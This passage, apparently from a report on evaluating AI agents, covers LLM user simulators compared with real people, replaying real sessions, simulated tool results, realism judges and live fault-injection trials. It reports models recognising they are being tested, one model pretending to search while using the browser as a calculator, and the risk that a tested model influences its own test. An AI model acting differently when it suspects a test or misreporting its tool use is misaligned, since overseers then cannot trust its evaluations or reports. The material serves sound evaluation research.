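Many tests also use a language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, using the same customer-service agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

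The simulators were wordier and more cooperative than real customers. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulators also tended to supply details before the agent asked and to complain less. These habits can hide the effect of an injected fault. For example, a simulated customer who repeats "direct flights only" in every message gives the booking agent more chances to notice a wrong search result than a less talkative customer would.

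*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the kinds of failure also differ between simulated users and people. Agents gave wrong or incomplete output in 31.4% of cases with simulated users, but in 12.2% to 23.6% with different groups of people. They chose the right action but got its details wrong in 32.2% of cases with simulated users and in 23.2% to 45.8% with people. This second rate was highest for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a problem which can't be seen from the single figure for simulated users.

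*AppWorld-UL* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. Reviewers judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies to be wrong, and the agent's score changed only modestly with the simulator, from 39.2 with GPT-4.1 to 44.5 with GPT-5. But the reviewers assessed each reply by whether a person would answer the question similarly, and every reply can pass that check even if far too few of them sound like vague or impatient customers.

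Better instructions may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to address the differences they had found. On 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They suggest running the full test with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank the same.

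### Starting from real use

Testers can take the situation from usage records instead of inventing it. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Statements of suspicion and the other signs of test awareness occurred in these replies at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

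The method also produces forecasts that developers can check after release. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Its estimates of the rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and an actual rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live service, which they consider fixable.

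The booking agent's developers could use the same approach by replaying a real session up to the payment and then discarding the provider's reply. The fault would then occur in a conversation with a real customer's wording and history. The developers would first have to remove names and card numbers, preferably replacing them with realistic fake ones, because a conversation full of blanks may look like a test.

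*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also continues real sessions, and it checks how realistic the continuations are. A judge compares both the original session and its continuation with other real sessions. If the continuation looks less real than the original, the test has added something artificial. Some of the comparison sessions contain misbehaviour, so the judge cannot treat misbehaviour as a sign of a test.

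Agents also need believable tool results, and an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had a second model invent the results. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A judge shown real and simulated continuations mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without these aids.

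### Why a realism judge can miss what the model notices

When no suitable recording exists, a judge can help make an invented scenario more believable. Ahlqvist and colleagues worked with Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and the tools while another is under test. A copy of the tested model criticised each planned message, compared the revised versions and picked the one that looked most like real use. The table shows how often the tested model then judged the whole test more realistic than a real conversation:

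| Tested model | Ordinary test | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Every model improved but still recognised most of the tests. The revisions also made the tests fit their purpose less well, especially for GPT-5.5. A fault-injection test should therefore keep the fault fixed and let the judge change only what surrounds it.

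A model used as a judge can help remove only the signs of artificiality it recognises. For example, if the real payment provider's reference numbers end in a check digit and the simulator makes up all the digits, an agent that has handled many real payments might notice that the numbers are invalid. The judge may find them plausible, in which case revising the test until it approves would leave the flaw in place. The 49.5% result has a related weakness, because the judge was based on GPT-5.4 and the model under test was the newer GPT-5.5.

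Using a copy of the tested model as the judge reduces this mismatch, but a model answering a direct question about realism may attend to different things from one that is booking a flight. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that using a copy also gives the tested model some influence over its own test, although they saw no sign that any model exploited this. A judge that looks only for stated suspicion is even weaker, since it would have approved most of the tests that GPT-5.5 could identify as tests.

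### Checking on a live system

A live trial, like GPT-Red's attack on the real vending machine, shows whether a result holds outside the simulation. The booking agent's developers could have staff buy refundable tickets while the wrapper discards some of the payment provider's replies. Suppose the agent pays twice in 2% of simulated runs with this fault but in 8 of 60 live ones. The live rate is then probably between 6% and 25%, and the simulation underestimates how often the agent pays twice. The developers should enforce a spending limit on the card itself, because an agent that wrongly believes the trial is simulated may spend carelessly.
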